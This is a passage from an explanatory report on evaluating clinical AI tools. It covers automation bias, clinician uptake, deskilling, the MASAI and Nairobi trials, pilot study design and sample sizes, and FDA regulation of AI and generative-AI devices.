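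Agreement among the pathologists also improved, with kappa rising from 0.55 to 0.76. Better agreement alone would be weak evidence of benefit, because eight pathologists who all follow the same AI will agree even when it is wrong. The rise in accuracy makes the evidence more convincing.

In *Impact of AI on Breast Cancer Detection Rates in Mammography by Radiologists*, a 2025 study from Singapore, senior trainees found 55.4% of cancers without AI and 64.1% with it. Consultants went from 68.5% to 70.5%, a difference that could be due to chance. Less experienced readers gained more, as in the aneurysm study. A hospital that uses an app mainly to support new nurses should therefore expect it to correct more mistakes and, if the other experiments are a guide, to mislead more people.

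### The emergency department trial

A tool can help or mislead staff only if they open it. *Doctors Stop Using ED AI As Shifts Progress* (Yesil, 2026) describes a four-week trial of SHAKED in a busy emergency department. SHAKED uses several language models to advise doctors and is not an image-reading app. The trial, published in *Nature Medicine*, followed 1,138 patients in two parallel units, one with the tool and one without.

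Doctors' use of SHAKED fell from 68% to 30% over the four weeks. It also fell within each shift, and every extra hour at work reduced the odds of a doctor opening it by 28% (confidence interval 17% to 38%). Odds are the chance of something happening divided by the chance of it not happening. If a doctor opened the tool for 60% of patients at the start of a shift, a 28% fall in the odds each hour would reduce that to about 29% after four hours and 10% after eight.

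Yesil attributes the decline in use to fatigue. That is plausible for the fall within shifts, although the later hours may also have been busier. Tiredness late in a shift doesn't explain why use also fell from week to week. Doctors may have found that they learned little from the tool. The odds of their using it were about three times as high for radiology consultations, which suggests that they were choosing where it was worth the effort.

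Poor advice doesn't seem to have been the main problem, since experts judged 99 of 100 sampled outputs appropriate and the researchers found no adverse events. But patients stayed an average of 4.9 hours in both units, and a 9-minute reduction in consultation time could have been due to chance. Low use would dilute any benefit. If the nurse in the 100-wound example opened her app for only 30 of every 100 wounds, and those were typical wounds, the gain would shrink from 12 correct answers to between 3 and 4.

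A pilot should report use by week and by hour of the shift. An average over the first two weeks could make a tool seem well established when staff are giving it up.

### Colonoscopy without the AI

Regular use of an AI might also change how well people work without it. The best-known evidence is a 2025 study of colonoscopy by Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, which Zhou (2025) reviews in detail in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*. Four Polish centres introduced software that highlights possible growths on the live video, and doctors used it for some patients but not others. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without the software in the three months before it was introduced and the three months after.

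Doctors working without AI found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 colonoscopies before their hospitals introduced AI and 22.4% of 648 afterward. The drop was 6 percentage points, with a confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5. All 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, so inexperience can't explain the drop.

The study was observational, so something else that changed at the same time may have caused the drop. Zhou notes that it isn't clear whether the patients examined without AI were chosen at random, and that the researchers didn't report how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani points out that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382, so doctors may have been more rushed. He also doubts that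 people with decades of experience could lose a skill in three months.

The later group had more men (45% compared with 38%), and men were more likely to have adenomas, so this difference should have raised the detection rate slightly. The drop also remained after the researchers adjusted for sex and age. They didn't adjust for workload, so it is harder to rule out as an explanation.

A later Norwegian study, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no clear loss of skill. It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. Experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3% of patients before the AI period and 27.2% after it. The confidence interval for the change includes a fall to about 23%, so a moderate loss remains possible. Inexperienced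 doctors improved from 31.9% to 39.5% while they had the AI, but the team found no lasting gain or loss after it was removed.

The two studies also differ in that the Polish doctors were still using AI for other patients, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any effect may wear off once doctors stop using AI. Doctors who expect a box to appear around a growth may search less actively when the AI is off, without having lost the ability to search.

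The Polish team describes its own work as hypothesis-generating, which seems right, in a reply printed alongside *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, a letter by van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025). The letter recommends that hospitals track performance with and without AI separately and schedule periods of practice with it switched off. A hospital introducing a wound app could do this cheaply by having nurses stage the wounds in a set of photographs unaided, before they get the app and every few months afterwards.

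### "A clinician makes the final decision"

Giving a nurse the final decision doesn't ensure that she will notice when the app's answer is wrong, though developers and hospitals often present human review as the safeguard against an AI's mistakes. Clinicians tend to want that review too. Tele-emergency doctors in the survey *Artificial Intelligence in Prehospital Tele-Emergency Medicine* consistently wrote that a human should make every final decision.

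In the 100-wound example, the nurse's review stopped 5 of the app's 13 errors from reaching patients' records, but she also ignored 10 correct answers. Without her review, accuracy would have been 87% instead of 82%. This isn't a sufficient reason to remove her, because the 5 errors she stopped might have been the most dangerous ones, and she can notice things outside the app's task, such as a wound that isn't a pressure injury or a photograph filed under the wrong patient.

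Review works best when the clinician can judge the case independently and has time to do so. The very experienced radiologists in the aneurysm study could recognise a normal loop in a blood vessel regardless of what the software had marked. Review works less well when staff use the app because they find the task difficult. If nurses stage only 30% to 70% of wounds correctly by eye, they will often be unable to tell which of the app's answers are wrong.

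Clinicians may also accept an answer they doubt. Two radiologists in Kim and colleagues' study said they would feel compelled to follow up an AI finding for legal reasons, even if they didn't believe it. In the Science Media Centre's collection, Allan Tucker makes a similar point about having to defend overruling an AI that later turns out to have been right. A hospital that wants clinicians to properly review the app's answers has to make it safe for them to disagree, for example by giving nurses an easy way to get a second opinion.

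Warnings help only partly. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* reports experiments with a fictitious diagnostic task in which warnings reduced the influence of an AI's mistakes. But *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* describes clinicians who followed wrong advice on chest X-rays after being told that the system was unreliable, and Sánchez cites a trial in which training in AI didn't stop doctors from being misled. Hiding uncertain answers, as the Munich app did, has mixed effects. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) found that letting an AI withhold answers made automation bias less harmful overall but led clinicians to miss more cases of disease, perhaps because some took the lack of an answer as reassurance.

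A hospital can test human review before relying on it. Suppose 20 nurses each stage 100 stored photographs with the app's answers on screen, under ordinary time limits and without knowing which answers are wrong. The photographs should include the app's own real mistakes, since nurses would easily spot absurd ones, and the mistakes should be about as common as on the ward. If 13 of every 100 answers are wrong, the nurses will see 260 wrong answers in total. Because each nurse's responses tend to be similar (assuming an intracluster correlation of 0.1), these give about as much information as 118 independent ones. If the nurses reject half, the confidence interval runs from about 41% to 59%.

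The team should also count how many correct answers the nurses reject, and compare the final results with those of nurses working alone and of the app alone. Using stored photographs keeps deliberately wrong advice away from real patients. But the nurses will know it is a test, so they will probably catch more errors than they would at the end of a night shift. If they catch only half of the errors even in the test, six or seven of every 100 wounds would go into the record with the app's wrong stage.

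## The larger studies needed before patients rely on an app

A hospital may know how accurate an app is and how often its nurses accept the app's mistakes without knowing whether patients do better with it. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, a 2026 review, concludes that such systems clearly change what clinicians do, but that the evidence that they change patient outcomes is much weaker. Each remaining claim needs a different kind of study, so a bigger pilot won't fill this gap.

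| Claim | Study | Main cost | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| The app is accurate in other hospitals | Accuracy study at several sites | A specialist's time for every wound | What nurses do with the answers |
| Nurses stage wounds better with the app | The same nurses stage wounds with and without it | Staff time, and weeks between readings | Behaviour on a real shift |
| Patients do better, or no worse | Randomised trial | Thousands of patients, often years | Other settings, later versions, rare harms |
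| The benefit appears when a hospital adopts the app | Staged introduction across wards | Data from every ward throughout | Effects too small or slow to show up |

The reference standard is usually the largest expense in an accuracy study. If a specialist needs ten minutes at the bedside for each of 1,000 wounds, the study takes 167 hours of her time. A study that compares readers with and without the app is cheaper because it can use stored photographs. *Diagnostic accuracy of artificial intelligence-assisted radiology assessment of cancer*, a review of 34 studies, recommends comparing readers with and without AI because most accuracy studies in radiology compare AI alone with clinicians.

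In a randomised trial, chance decides who receives care with the app, so the two groups differ only by chance in everything else, including things nobody thought to measure. The Munich before-and-after comparison lacked this protection. Randomising individual patients is most efficient, but a nurse who has used the app for one patient may stage the next patient's wound better without it. The team can avoid this by randomising nurses or whole wards, though it then needs more patients because of the design effect.

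A staged introduction, or stepped-wedge trial, suits a hospital that has already decided to adopt the app. *PRIME 2.0*, a checklist for studies of AI in heart imaging, describes it as gradually introducing the AI to all sites. In a hospital with eight wards, for example, none would have the app in the first month, and two more wards, chosen at random, would start using it each month after that. The team can compare each ward with its own earlier results and with the wards still waiting in the same month, so they are less likely to mistake the effects of a busy winter for those of the app. With only eight wards, though, a staffing crisis on one of them could still distort the result.

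### STARD-AI

*The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence* (Sounderajah, Guni and colleagues, September 2025) adds 18 new or modified items to STARD 2015, an older checklist for studies of diagnostic tests. More than 240 people took part in the Delphi process used to develop STARD-AI. A live pilot that reports accuracy should use the guideline alongside DECIDE-AI. Small studies are likely to have trouble with five of STARD-AI's requirements.

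Authors have to state how many cases they intended to include and how they arrived at that number. "Every wound we could photograph in two weeks" is an honest answer, but it shows that nobody worked out beforehand how precise the result would be. One team studying an AI that analyses sound left this item blank in its completed copy of *The STARD-AI (Standards for Reporting of Diagnostic accuracy-Artificial Intelligence) checklist*, along with the items on adverse events, error analysis and registration.

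Authors also have to say whether their patients formed a consecutive, random or convenience series. A convenience series consists of whoever was easy to include. If nurses photograph wounds only when the ward is quiet, the study will miss the hurried photographs that the app will have to read once it is in use.

A third item is how the team handled indeterminate results from either the app or the reference standard. This includes Guo and colleagues' removal of half their photographs and any wound that the specialist couldn't stage.

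The report must name the intended users and the expertise they need. "Nurses" is too vague if the study used wound specialists and the hospital plans to give the app to temporary staff. Okita and colleagues' leishmaniasis app has a similar mismatch, since it was meant for community health workers but tested at referral centres.

Finally, authors have to say whether their cases reflect the mix expected in the intended population. In an external validation, they also have to say how the test data differ from the training data. Sheng and colleagues used 13 photographs of each stage, which doesn't reflect the mix on any ordinary ward. In Munich, Stage 3 wounds were much less common on the wards than in the stored images, and readers need to know this to judge why the app's score fell.

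### The MASAI trial

The best example of large-scale evidence comes from breast screening. In most European programmes, two radiologists read every mammogram, but there are too few radiologists. The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI) tested whether AI would allow one radiologist to read most mammograms without missing more cancers. Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025) describe the trial in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening*.

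Between April 2021 and December 2022, 106,106 women came for screening at four sites in southwest Sweden, and 172 declined to take part. Software randomly assigned each examination to one of two groups after the radiographer had taken the images, so neither the woman nor the radiographer knew which group she was in. In the AI group, a commercial program called Transpara gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. For the higher scores, the program also marked suspicious areas, which radiologists were told to display only after reading the images themselves. In the other group, two radiologists read every examination without AI.

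| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Women recalled for more tests | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| False alarms | 772 | 765 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |

Radiologists using AI did 44% fewer readings and found 29% more cancers (confidence interval 9% to 51%), with almost the same number of false alarms. Standard screening found cancer in only about five of every 1,000 women, so a pilot with 1,000 women would have been too small to show the increase in cancers found.

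The AI produced no score for 368 examinations (0.7%). These women received standard care, but the team still analysed them as part of the AI group. This approach, called intention to treat, keeps people in the group they were randomly assigned to. It preserves the balance between the groups and counts the software's failures as part of its performance.

Larger programmes have published similar results without randomisation. According to *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*, a German evaluation of 463,094 women found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 with AI and 5.7 without it. In *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, Ciurescu, Buciu and colleagues (2026) combined five non-randomised studies and found a 22% increase in detection. Three prospective trials, randomised or with paired readings, showed a 13% increase, with an interval from 17% fewer cancers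 to 55% more. Ciurescu and colleagues note that confounding (other differences between the groups) would produce this pattern. The warning is reasonable, but the randomised MASAI trial found a larger increase than the non-randomised studies, so confounding isn't needed to explain those studies' results.

Ciurescu and colleagues pooled 14 studies of AI reading mammograms alone. The average AUROC was 0.89, but they calculate that a new study could plausibly get anything from 0.73 to 0.96. They conclude that a programme can't rely on the average and has to test the AI locally.

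### Why the researchers counted interval cancers

A detection rate counts the cancers that screening finds but not those it misses. It can also rise because of overdiagnosis, which means finding cancers that grow so slowly they would never make a woman ill. Finding these cancers leads to surgery and worry without any benefit.

An interval cancer is one diagnosed between a normal screening result and the next round, often because the woman has noticed a lump. These cancers tend to be more aggressive, according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*. The number of interval cancers should fall if an AI finds dangerous cancers earlier, but it stays the same if the AI only adds harmless ones to the total. Researchers have to wait to count interval cancers, and the MASAI team published its count in January 2026, three years after the last woman joined.

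*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and colleagues, 2026) reports 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it, a ratio of 0.88 with a confidence interval of 0.65 to 1.18. MASAI was a non-inferiority trial, which tests whether a new method is worse than the old one by more than a margin set in advance. The margin was 20%, and the upper limit of the confidence interval, an 18% increase, is just inside it. Because interval cancers are so rare, the team had calculated that it would need 100,000 women.

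The trial therefore showed that AI-supported reading was not much worse on this measure, but did not show that it was better. Lund University's announcement, headed "Fewer missed cancer cases", reports a 12% reduction. The counts do differ by that much (82 against 93), but the true effect could be anything from 35% fewer cases to 18% more. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert position paper, describes the reduction as non-significant.

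Researchers can also use interval cancers to calculate sensitivity, because these are the cases screening missed. Screening found 338 of 420 cancers (80.5%) with AI and 262 of 355 (73.8%) without it, a statistically significant difference.

Screening with AI found 76 more cancers, but there were only 11 fewer interval cancers. Even a 35% reduction in interval cancers, the most favourable value in the confidence interval, would have meant about 33 fewer. So most of the extra cancers would probably not have come to light within two years. The next screening round might have found them at a later stage, in which case finding them early could help, or some may be overdiagnosed.

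Hernström and colleagues give reasons for optimism. AI-supported screening found no more low-grade in situ cancers, the type most likely to be harmless, than screening without AI (three in each group), and it found more triple-negative cancers, an aggressive type (16 compared with 6). But 33 of the 53 extra invasive cancers were grade I, the least aggressive grade. The next screening round would help to show whether the extra cancers were harmless. If the AI found cancers early, the women screened without it should have more cancers at that round, and if it found harmless ones, the AI group's excess should persist. Deaths from breast cancer would take much longer to measure.

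### The Nairobi trial

Better decisions by clinicians don't always lead to measurably better outcomes for patients. A 2026 trial in Kenya is an example, although its AI read clinicians' notes, not images. Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026), an NPR report, begins with a four-month-old boy who seemed to have a cold. The AI prompted the clinician to check his heart, and a specialist confirmed a heart defect. According to the report, treatment failures in the trial fell by 23%, but the fall was not statistically significant.

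*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, by Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, reports a trial at 16 clinics run by Penda Health, where clinical officers with a three-year diploma see most patients. The team randomised 103 officers, 52 to work with a tool called AI Consult and 51 to work without it. As an officer typed, the tool used OpenAI's GPT-4o to check the notes and showed a green, yellow or red signal. OpenAI gave Penda computing credits and technical advice but had no role in the study.

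Six Kenyan family physicians reviewed 2,000 consultations. The odds of an appropriate diagnosis were 1.74 times as high with the AI as without it, and the odds of an appropriate treatment plan were 1.71 times as high. An earlier study of 40,000 visits in the same clinics also found fewer errors with an almost identical tool.

The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included unresolved symptoms that brought the patient back, emergency care and death. Failure was slightly more common with the AI (102 of 4,693 patients, or 2.2%) than without it (94 of 4,654, or 2.0%), which the news report did not make clear. The 23% decrease it reported comes from an odds ratio of 0.77 (confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08), adjusted for clinic and clinical officer.

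The adjusted and raw figures probably point in opposite directions because the clinics contributed unequally to the two groups. One clinic contributed 1,088 patients to the AI group and 401 to the other group, while another contributed 90 and 585. For example, an AI might cut failures from 4% to 3% at a clinic with sicker patients and from 1% to 0.5% at another. If 800 of 1,000 AI patients attend the first clinic but only 200 of 1,000 others do, the AI group will have 25 failures and the other group 16, even though the AI helped at both clinics. In the trial, the estimates favoured the AI at 14 of the 16 clinics. The adjustment is sensible, but the result is still compatible with no benefit.

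Better notes could fail to produce better outcomes for several reasons. Most people who visit a primary care clinic recover whatever the clinician writes, so few outcomes can change. Fourteen days is also too short for some benefits to appear, and the boy with the heart defect might have counted as a success in either group. The physicians judged written records, which the AI was designed to improve. The trial found no clear improvement on more specific measures, such as correct antibiotic use and the treatment of high blood pressure. Clinicians fully followed the AI's advice in only 195 of 1,000 red alerts that the panel reviewed, though they partly followed it in another 573.

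The trial was also too small to detect a modest benefit. A common formula for the number of patients needed in each group is:

patients per group = 7.85 × (*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)) ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the expected failure rates without and with the AI, and 7.85 gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Agweyu and colleagues planned for failures to fall by half, from 2% to 1%. Detecting that drop takes about 2,300 patients per group, or 7,700 in total after allowing for a design effect of 1.5 and the loss of 10% of patients. They aimed for 9,000. On the same assumptions, detecting a fall to 1.5% would take about 36,000 patients, and a fall to 1.8% about 244,000. Bilal Mateen, one of the researchers, told NPR that a trial would need about 139,000 people to detect a meaningful difference.

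A trial of a wound app could be much smaller, because poor outcomes are more common. If 20% of pressure injuries got worse within a month and the app reduced this to 15%, the trial would need about 3,000 patients under the same assumptions. That is still 65 times the number of wounds in the Daejeon pilot.

### When a randomised trial is necessary

Researchers disagree about whether every diagnostic tool needs a trial of this kind. *Assessing the value of diagnostic tests*, a framework in the BMJ, argues that accuracy studies alone can't establish a test's clinical value. Hernström and colleagues say that a randomised trial measures the combined effect of the radiologist and the AI. In MASAI, radiologists knew the risk score as they read and could adjust how suspicious they were.

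Trials have also overturned earlier claims. *Randomised Controlled Trials in Medical AI* (Genin and Grote, 2021) describes an AI that appeared to outperform clinicians in a 2017 study but was less accurate than senior consultants in a randomised trial two years later.

A randomised trial may not measure anything patients would notice. *Randomised controlled trials evaluating artificial intelligence in clinical practice*, a review of 86 trials by Han, Acosta and colleagues, found that 70 (81%) had a positive main result. Most of those results concerned diagnostic yield or performance, such as how many growths a doctor found, and most trials took place at a single centre.

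The argument for skipping a trial starts from the fact that a test helps patients mainly through the treatment that follows. A hospital checks a new thermometer against the old one rather than running a trial to see whether patients live longer, because doctors already know what to do about a fever. *Using patient management as a surrogate for patient health outcomes* sets out this reasoning for tests that detect more cases. A comparative accuracy study shows that the new test finds the extra cases, and separate evidence shows that treating those patients does more good than harm.

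The time trials take is another argument against requiring one for every tool. MASAI tested version 1.7.0 of Transpara on women who joined from 2021, and its final results came out in 2026. Agweyu and colleagues describe their findings as a benchmark for one point in time, since newer models are likely to do better. Nobody can run a five-year trial of every update, but a hospital can repeat an accuracy study on each new version and monitor the results.

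The thermometer argument works only if the new tool identifies the same kind of patients as the old one, treatment works for those patients, and staff act on the results in the same way. For example, an app might take over from a wound specialist who stages every pressure injury from photographs. If the app and the specialist almost always give the same stage, treatment will hardly change, and accuracy studies with monitoring should be enough. In MASAI, the AI may not have identified the same kind of patients, because it helped radiologists find cancers that standard reading would have missed. Evidence about treating other breast cancers may not apply to these.

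An app that advises nurses doesn't meet the third condition, because it changes how a person makes a judgement rather than replacing an equivalent test. The experiments on automation bias show that the effect of such advice is hard to predict from its accuracy. A hospital should therefore compare care with and without the app, and introducing it in stages may be the most practical way to do so.

Another design needs fewer patients. *Sample size recalculation based on the overall success rate* discusses trials in which every patient has both tests and researchers randomise only those whose results disagree. If two methods of staging wounds agree for two thirds of patients, those patients would get the same treatment either way and can't contribute to a difference in outcomes. To detect the same effect, an ordinary trial would need to randomise about nine times as many patients. It would need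 to test only about three times as many, because the other design also tests patients it doesn't randomise. But treatment in that design follows one result or the other, so the trial can't show how nurses would weigh the app's answer against their own.

### Evidence in proportion to the app's role

The consequences of an error depend on what the app is allowed to do. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes a study, ScreenTrustCAD, in which two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI's result. Cases with a high enough AI score went to a consensus discussion even if neither radiologist had found them suspicious. An AI in this role can cause extra discussions and false alarms, but it can't cause the first two readers to overlook a cancer. A good accuracy study and a count of the extra work might be enough evidence for this use. A wound app could be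 used similarly if the nurse recorded the wound's stage before seeing the app's answer and a specialist reviewed any disagreement. If the nurse sees the app's answer before deciding, the hospital also needs a study comparing nurses with and without the app.

When an app is used for triage, its most dangerous errors are among the patients it doesn't refer, because they get less attention. MASAI, a trial of AI in breast screening, followed women in this group for two years. A hospital that wants to use an app to select which wounds a specialist sees should have the specialist examine a random sample of the wounds the app didn't refer. If none of 299 sampled wounds is deep, the hospital can rule out, with 95% confidence, that 1% or more of the unreferred wounds are deep.

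When an app acts without review, every error reaches a patient. The MASAI results don't support using AI this way. The program placed 655 examinations in its highest risk group, and radiologists were told to recall those women unless the finding was an obvious false alarm. They recalled only 38.9% of them, so an AI acting alone would have recalled about 400 more.

*Ethics of Autonomous AI Clinical Trials*, a 2026 study of expert opinion, considered an AI that screens for eye disease caused by diabetes. The experts wanted trials to explain how the AI compares with the care patients would otherwise get, including when a doctor would check for several conditions and the AI checks for one. A nurse who stages a wound may also notice an infection or a badly fitted mattress. A trial of an app that replaces her assessment should therefore count those problems too, with patient outcomes as its main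 result.

### What a pilot should pass on to the next study

A pilot is most dependable as a source of practical information for planning a larger study. The Daejeon team collected 46 wounds in two weeks in one unit, or 23 a week. To estimate an accuracy of about 87% to within 3 percentage points, the next study would need 483 wounds, according to the sample-size formula above. At the same rate, that unit could supply them in 21 weeks.

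Two other figures from a pilot increase the number of wounds the team needs. If the app gives no answer for 20% of wounds, because of poor photographs or low confidence, the team has to start with more wounds to get enough answers. If results also vary between nurses, with an intracluster correlation of 0.1 and 4.6 wounds per nurse, the design effect multiplies the number of answers needed by 1.36. The team then needs 657 answers from about 820 attempts, which would take the unit 36 weeks. It would also need about 143 nurses, and the Daejeon pilot had ten. About 18 similar units could do the work in two weeks each.

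A pilot with ten nurses is too small to estimate the correlation well, so a team should calculate the sample size for a range of values. The study needs about 710 attempts if the correlation is 0.05 and about 1,260 if it is 0.3. The pilot might still reveal one nurse whose photographs fail half the time.

A pilot can also be used to test the trial's procedures. In Nairobi, 889 of the 10,591 consenting patients had visits that departed from the protocol. Of these, 570 saw a clinical officer who hadn't joined the study, and 306 saw officers from both groups. A configuration error also briefly gave some officers in the control group access to the AI. Two weeks of practice on two wards might expose problems like these while they are still easy to fix.

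The team should decide before the pilot which results would lead it to proceed, make changes or stop. For a pilot of 46 wounds, the criteria might look like this:

| Result | Proceed | Change something and repeat | Stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eligible patients who join | At least 60% | 30% to 59% | Under 30% |
| Wounds without an answer | 0 to 4 | 5 to 11 | 12 or more |
| Nurses who complete every critical task unaided | All | All but one or two, with a fixable cause | Three or more fail |
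| Critical errors | None | One, with a cause the team can remove | Two or more |

These numbers are only examples, and each team has to choose limits that suit its own app and patients. It can check a limit by calculating how likely apps with different failure rates are to meet it. An app with a true rate of failing to answer for 5% of wounds has a 92% chance of meeting the "0 to 4" limit. The chance falls to 51% at a true rate of 10%, and to 3% at 20%. This limit would therefore stop a seriously unreliable app from going straight to a larger study, but a borderline one would pass about half the time.

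Some criteria should apply during the study as well as at the end. A critical error should pause the pilot immediately. In Nairobi, an independent board reviewed safety after the first 1,000 patients and could recommend suspending the trial. In MASAI, an interim analysis of about 80,000 women, described by Sánchez, found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 with AI and 5.1 without, enough to show that detection had not fallen. Hernström and colleagues withheld that result from the participating radiologists, except the trial's leader, until every woman had enrolled, so that it couldn't change how they read mammograms.

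The team should publish its criteria with a date, for example in a trial registry, before the first patient joins. Otherwise, if the app gives no answer for 9 of 46 wounds, a team that has spent a year on it may decide only then that 20% is acceptable.

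## What regulators accept as evidence

A company can legally sell a diagnostic app in the United States, the European Union or the United Kingdom without showing that patients do better with it. None of these regulators sets a minimum sample size for a wound app, and reviewers may accept tests on stored photographs without a prospective study. The Daejeon pilot alone would still be unlikely to satisfy them, because they expect accuracy results from independent data that represent the intended patients, along with evidence on risks, software quality and use errors.

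| | United States | European Union | Great Britain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who reviews a wound app | FDA | A notified body, an organisation that a government designates to check devices | An approved body, or nobody outside the company if the app is in the lowest risk class |
| Main question | Is it as safe and effective as a similar device already on sale? | Does the clinical evidence support the intended use? | Much the same as in the EU, under older rules |
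| Trial of patient outcomes | Rarely required | Rarely required | Rarely required for sale, but the health service may want better evidence |

Northern Ireland follows the EU's device rules. In all three systems, a hospital can use an unauthorised app in a study if the study has ethics approval and, for some devices, the regulator's permission. This doesn't allow the company to sell the app.

### Clearance in the United States

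Most AI devices reach the American market through a route called 510(k). The manufacturer shows that the new device is "substantially equivalent" to a similar one already legally on sale, known as the predicate. The two must have the same intended use, and any technical differences must not make the new device less safe or effective. For software that reads images, the evidence is usually a test on stored images with known diagnoses. Manufacturers sometimes also compare how clinicians read the images with and without the software.

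TechTarget's *Less than 1% of FDA-cleared AI devices tested for clinical benefits* (2026) describes the route as requiring only equivalence to an existing tool, which is slightly too simple because reviewers also want performance data. But a comparison with the existing tool, called the predicate, is only as informative as the evidence behind that predicate. If each new app could be up to 2 percentage points less sensitive than the one before it, the fifth could be 10 points less sensitive than the original even though every app had passed its comparison. These numbers are hypothetical, since FDA has no fixed margin of this kind.

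A new type of device with low or moderate risk has no predicate and can use the De Novo route. The manufacturer must show that the device is safe and effective in its own right, which often takes a clinical study. DermaSensor, the skin cancer device tested at 22 clinics, came to market this way in January 2024. Once FDA grants a De Novo request, the device can serve as a predicate, so a second company may need much less evidence than the first. The highest-risk devices need premarket approval, which requires clinical evidence of safety and effectiveness.

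### FDA's draft guidance on AI devices

In January 2025 FDA published draft guidance on what manufacturers should submit for AI-enabled software. It was still a draft in October 2026. FDA had put its completion on a second-tier list for fiscal 2026. According to Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, it is now among the top priorities for fiscal 2027, which began in October. The final version will probably have a different title, because FDA now writes "super intelligence" for AI in all its documents, as RAPS's *FDA to refer to AI as ‘super intelligence’ going forward* reports. (RAPS is a professional society for people who work on medical regulation.)

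The draft's recommendations aren't binding, but they show what reviewers look for. FDA wants to know whether the test data are independent of the training data, for example because they were "sampled from completely different clinical sites", and whether the developers had access to the test data. It recommends that manufacturers name the sites, give the dates and size of each dataset, explain how the data represent the intended patients, and check for misleading clues. If every melanoma photograph includes a ruler, a model may learn to recognise rulers, and a test set with the same rulers won't reveal the problem.

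By these standards, the Daejeon pilot would have an obvious weakness because some of the training photographs came from the same campus. An American reviewer might also ask whether patients in a South Korean intensive care unit resemble those in American hospitals, since the draft includes a warning about differences in demographics and medical practice. The company could address both concerns with a few hundred photographs from several American hospitals, which it might collect without changing any patient's care. The FDA would also expect evidence from human factors testing if use errors could cause serious harm.

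RAPS reports that two device makers' associations, AdvaMed and MDMA, asked for a more tailored approach because the draft focuses on complex AI devices and neglects simpler ones. Their objection is fair as it applies to paperwork, but even a simple wound app can fail on photographs from another hospital, so it seems reasonable to ask for an independent test set for any app that stages wounds.

### FDA's discussion paper on generative AI

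In August 2026, FDA published a separate discussion paper on devices that use generative AI. Eglovitch (2026), in *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*, quotes its definition, which covers models that produce synthetic content such as text or images. That would include an app that sends a wound photograph to a general multimodal model and displays a written assessment, but not one that only sorts wounds into four stages. FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, the page introducing the paper, states that the paper is neither draft nor final guidance and changes no policy.

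The most detailed account is *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) by Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies get such devices authorised. Under the discussion paper, FDA would judge risk by how independently the software acts and how much harm a wrong answer could do. Advice on whether to go to hospital with chest pain would rank high and advice on a cream for poison ivy low, even though the software only provides information in both cases. Adding "talk to your doctor" wouldn't lower the ranking.

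Testing would start with benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions and cases. These would cover safety, medical knowledge, results for different groups of patients, and whether answers stay the same when a question is repeated or reworded. The company would have to test the finished product, not just the underlying model. FDA would then want confirmation in more realistic conditions, and the paper lists five methods in order of increasing rigour:

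1. Tests on past data from real patients.
2. Shadow mode.
3. Conversations with actors playing patients.
4. Review of real cases by clinicians.
5. A prospective study, which may be a randomised trial.

FDA says it might not need a prospective study for every device. A small hospital pilot could therefore count towards the evidence, but its size would remain a problem. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, expects sample size and statistical analysis to be the hard part, and FDA asks for suggestions on both. Covington (2026), a law firm, reads FDA's paper as a sign that the agency doesn't intend to create a separate standard of evidence for generative AI.

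The most contentious idea is that FDA might accept more uncertainty before a device goes on sale if the company monitors it more closely afterwards. Innolitics strongly favours this. It argues that a study before launch tests one version on one group of patients, while monitoring can catch failures nobody predicted. The firm also points out that studies before launch can bankrupt a company before it has sold anything. Lenz notes that FDA has offered similar trades before but has been reluctant to make them in practice.

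Monitoring is a good way to catch unforeseen failures, but it detects errors only after patients have been exposed to them. Suppose an app makes a serious error on 1% of cases, a hospital uses it for 1,000 cases a month, and clinicians review a random 100 of them. The clinicians have a 63% chance of seeing at least one serious error in the first month. By then the app will have made serious errors on about ten patients. That may be acceptable for an app that suggests wound dressings, but it is less acceptable for one that decides who sees a surgeon.

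*How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (Reuter, 2026) reports that patients, health care providers and device companies sent the FDA hundreds of comments. The American Medical Association, which represents doctors, has called for risk-based oversight that protects patients while supporting innovation. RAPS's *This Week at FDA* reports that a senator has released a draft bill that would give the FDA new powers over AI.

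### The study of 1,357 authorised devices

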